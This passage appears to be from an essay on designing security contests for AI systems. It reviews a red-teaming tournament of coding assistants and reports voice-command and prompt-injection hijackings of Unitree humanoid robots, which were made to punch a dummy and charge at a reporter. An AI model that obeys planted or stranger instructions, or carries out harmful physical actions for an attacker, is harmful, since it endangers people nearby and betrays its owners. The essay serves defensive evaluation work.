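Sahai and colleagues say the assistants got consistently safer. But the share of attacks they stopped rose only slightly, and most of the gain in score came from teams learning to keep their assistants useful. The attackers were improving too, and from the second tournament they had 200 unscored practice conversations with each defender. Stopping a similar share of attacks from better attackers may well be progress, but the contest can't measure how much. DARPA had trouble comparing its two desert routes, but the desert did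 not adapt to the vehicles between races. This problem comes from having live opponents, so a physical attack contest would have it too.

The assistants got much better at refusing malicious requests but no better at writing secure code. Sahai and colleagues think this is because secure and insecure programs often differ in subtle ways, and because refusing doesn't help when the request is innocent. Many of the insecure programs were robustness failures, since an ordinary programmer could receive the same code without anyone attacking the system. Language systems therefore have robustness failures too, and an attack contest that pays only for forbidden actions would miss them.

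Language systems can break down during a contest, just as physical machines can. A loose wire put a vehicle out of the 2005 desert race. In the third tournament, 119 of one defending team's conversations ended in what seem to have been technical failures, and the scoring counted all of them against the team. If those conversations had gone like its others, the team would have roughly tied for first place instead of coming third.

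The second-place team's results in that tournament show how strongly results can depend on the opponents. The team lost 131 of its 200 conversations with one attacking team and 36 of 200 with another, but only four of the 600 with the other three teams. If all 1,000 conversations were independent, the interval for its failure rate would be about 15% to 20%. But the contest had only five attackers, and a sixth might have failed every time or succeeded most of the time.

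The rankings changed a lot between tournaments, apparently because defenders trained on the attacks that had beaten them. Attackers who did well therefore revealed their best methods, which gave them a reason to save those methods for the final. Sahai and colleagues suggest more frequent rounds, or a contest that never stops, with rankings based on an average over time. Either would be practical for software but very expensive with vehicles. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won among the defenders and Purdue University among the attackers, according to Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI*.

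### Robots that obey speech

Some humanoid robots now use a language model to interpret speech and turn it into actions. At GEEKCON, a security event in Shanghai, researchers gained full control of an internet-connected Unitree humanoid, which costs about 100,000 yuan ($14,200), by talking to it. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) reports that they then used it to take over a second, offline robot in under three minutes. On their command, the hijacked robot walked up to a mannequin and hit it, according to Villpress' *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*.

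In December 2025, a researcher took over a Unitree humanoid in front of a reporter. After about a minute, the robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist (Qiao, 2025, *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*). Later that month, at a hacker congress in Hamburg, researchers showed they could control Unitree's G1 humanoid through its language agent and, separately, by radio. In a recorded demonstration, a G1 punched a test dummy when it heard a codeword (heise online, *39C3*).

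These events are weaker evidence than three separate contests would be, because the same few people from the security company Darknavy were behind all of them and the humanoids all came from one maker. The reports also omit how many attempts failed beforehand, so nobody can calculate a success rate. The events do show that such takeovers are possible on a robot people can buy. Two other researchers found a wireless flaw in four Unitree models, two humanoids and two four-legged robots, and the weaknesses behind it were still in the robots' software on September 20, 2025. The flaw did not involve language, and an infected robot could infect others nearby, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

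As with language systems, anyone who owns one of these robots can try thousands of attack sentences on it, and one that works will probably work on other robots with the same software. Speech also makes it harder to tell whose instructions the robot should follow. A chatbot's user is whoever types, but a robot in a shop hears customers, children and the radio. A stranger's remark may affect its language model much like instructions planted in an email. A contest for such robots would have to specify whose voice the robot should obey and test whether it ignores everyone else's.

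Robots controlled by language agents can cause physical harm, as other machines can, and some of their flaws are just as slow to repair. Unitree told the researchers that it could fix the radio flaw only in its next generation of hardware, and the researchers say that more than 50,000 of the robots have been sold. Delaying publication until a fix exists would protect future buyers but not the owners of those robots. Unitree could fix problems with the language agent sooner. In the Hamburg demonstration, the agent could run commands with full control of the robot's operating system. Removing that access would limit the damage even if people could still mislead the agent, and it seems more dependable than training the agent never to be misled.

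An attacker who can make a robot throw a punch could also quietly watch through the camera in its head, and an organiser who counted only violent movements would miss this. Robots also hurt people when there is no known attack. A researcher told Qiao that an out-of-control robot had injured a colleague's foot, and that a four-legged robot had slammed into children at a Beijing conference in August 2025. A robot that passed a security contest could still cause incidents like these.

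Simulation is only partly suited to testing these robots. VicOne's contest includes prompt injection against a simulated robot, which can show that the language model issues a dangerous command. Simulation is less reliable for showing what happens next, such as whether the robot keeps its balance or a safety limit stops its arm.

An organiser could combine simulation with physical testing by splitting the contest into two stages. Entrants would search for attacks in a simulator, where 20,000 attempts cost little, and the organiser would then replay the successful ones on a real robot behind a barrier, with a switch to cut its power. If 100 distinct attacks worked in the simulator, replaying each one three times at ten minutes a run would take 50 hours. The organiser should also replay a random sample of the failed attacks, because an attack that fails in the simulator may work on the real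 robot.
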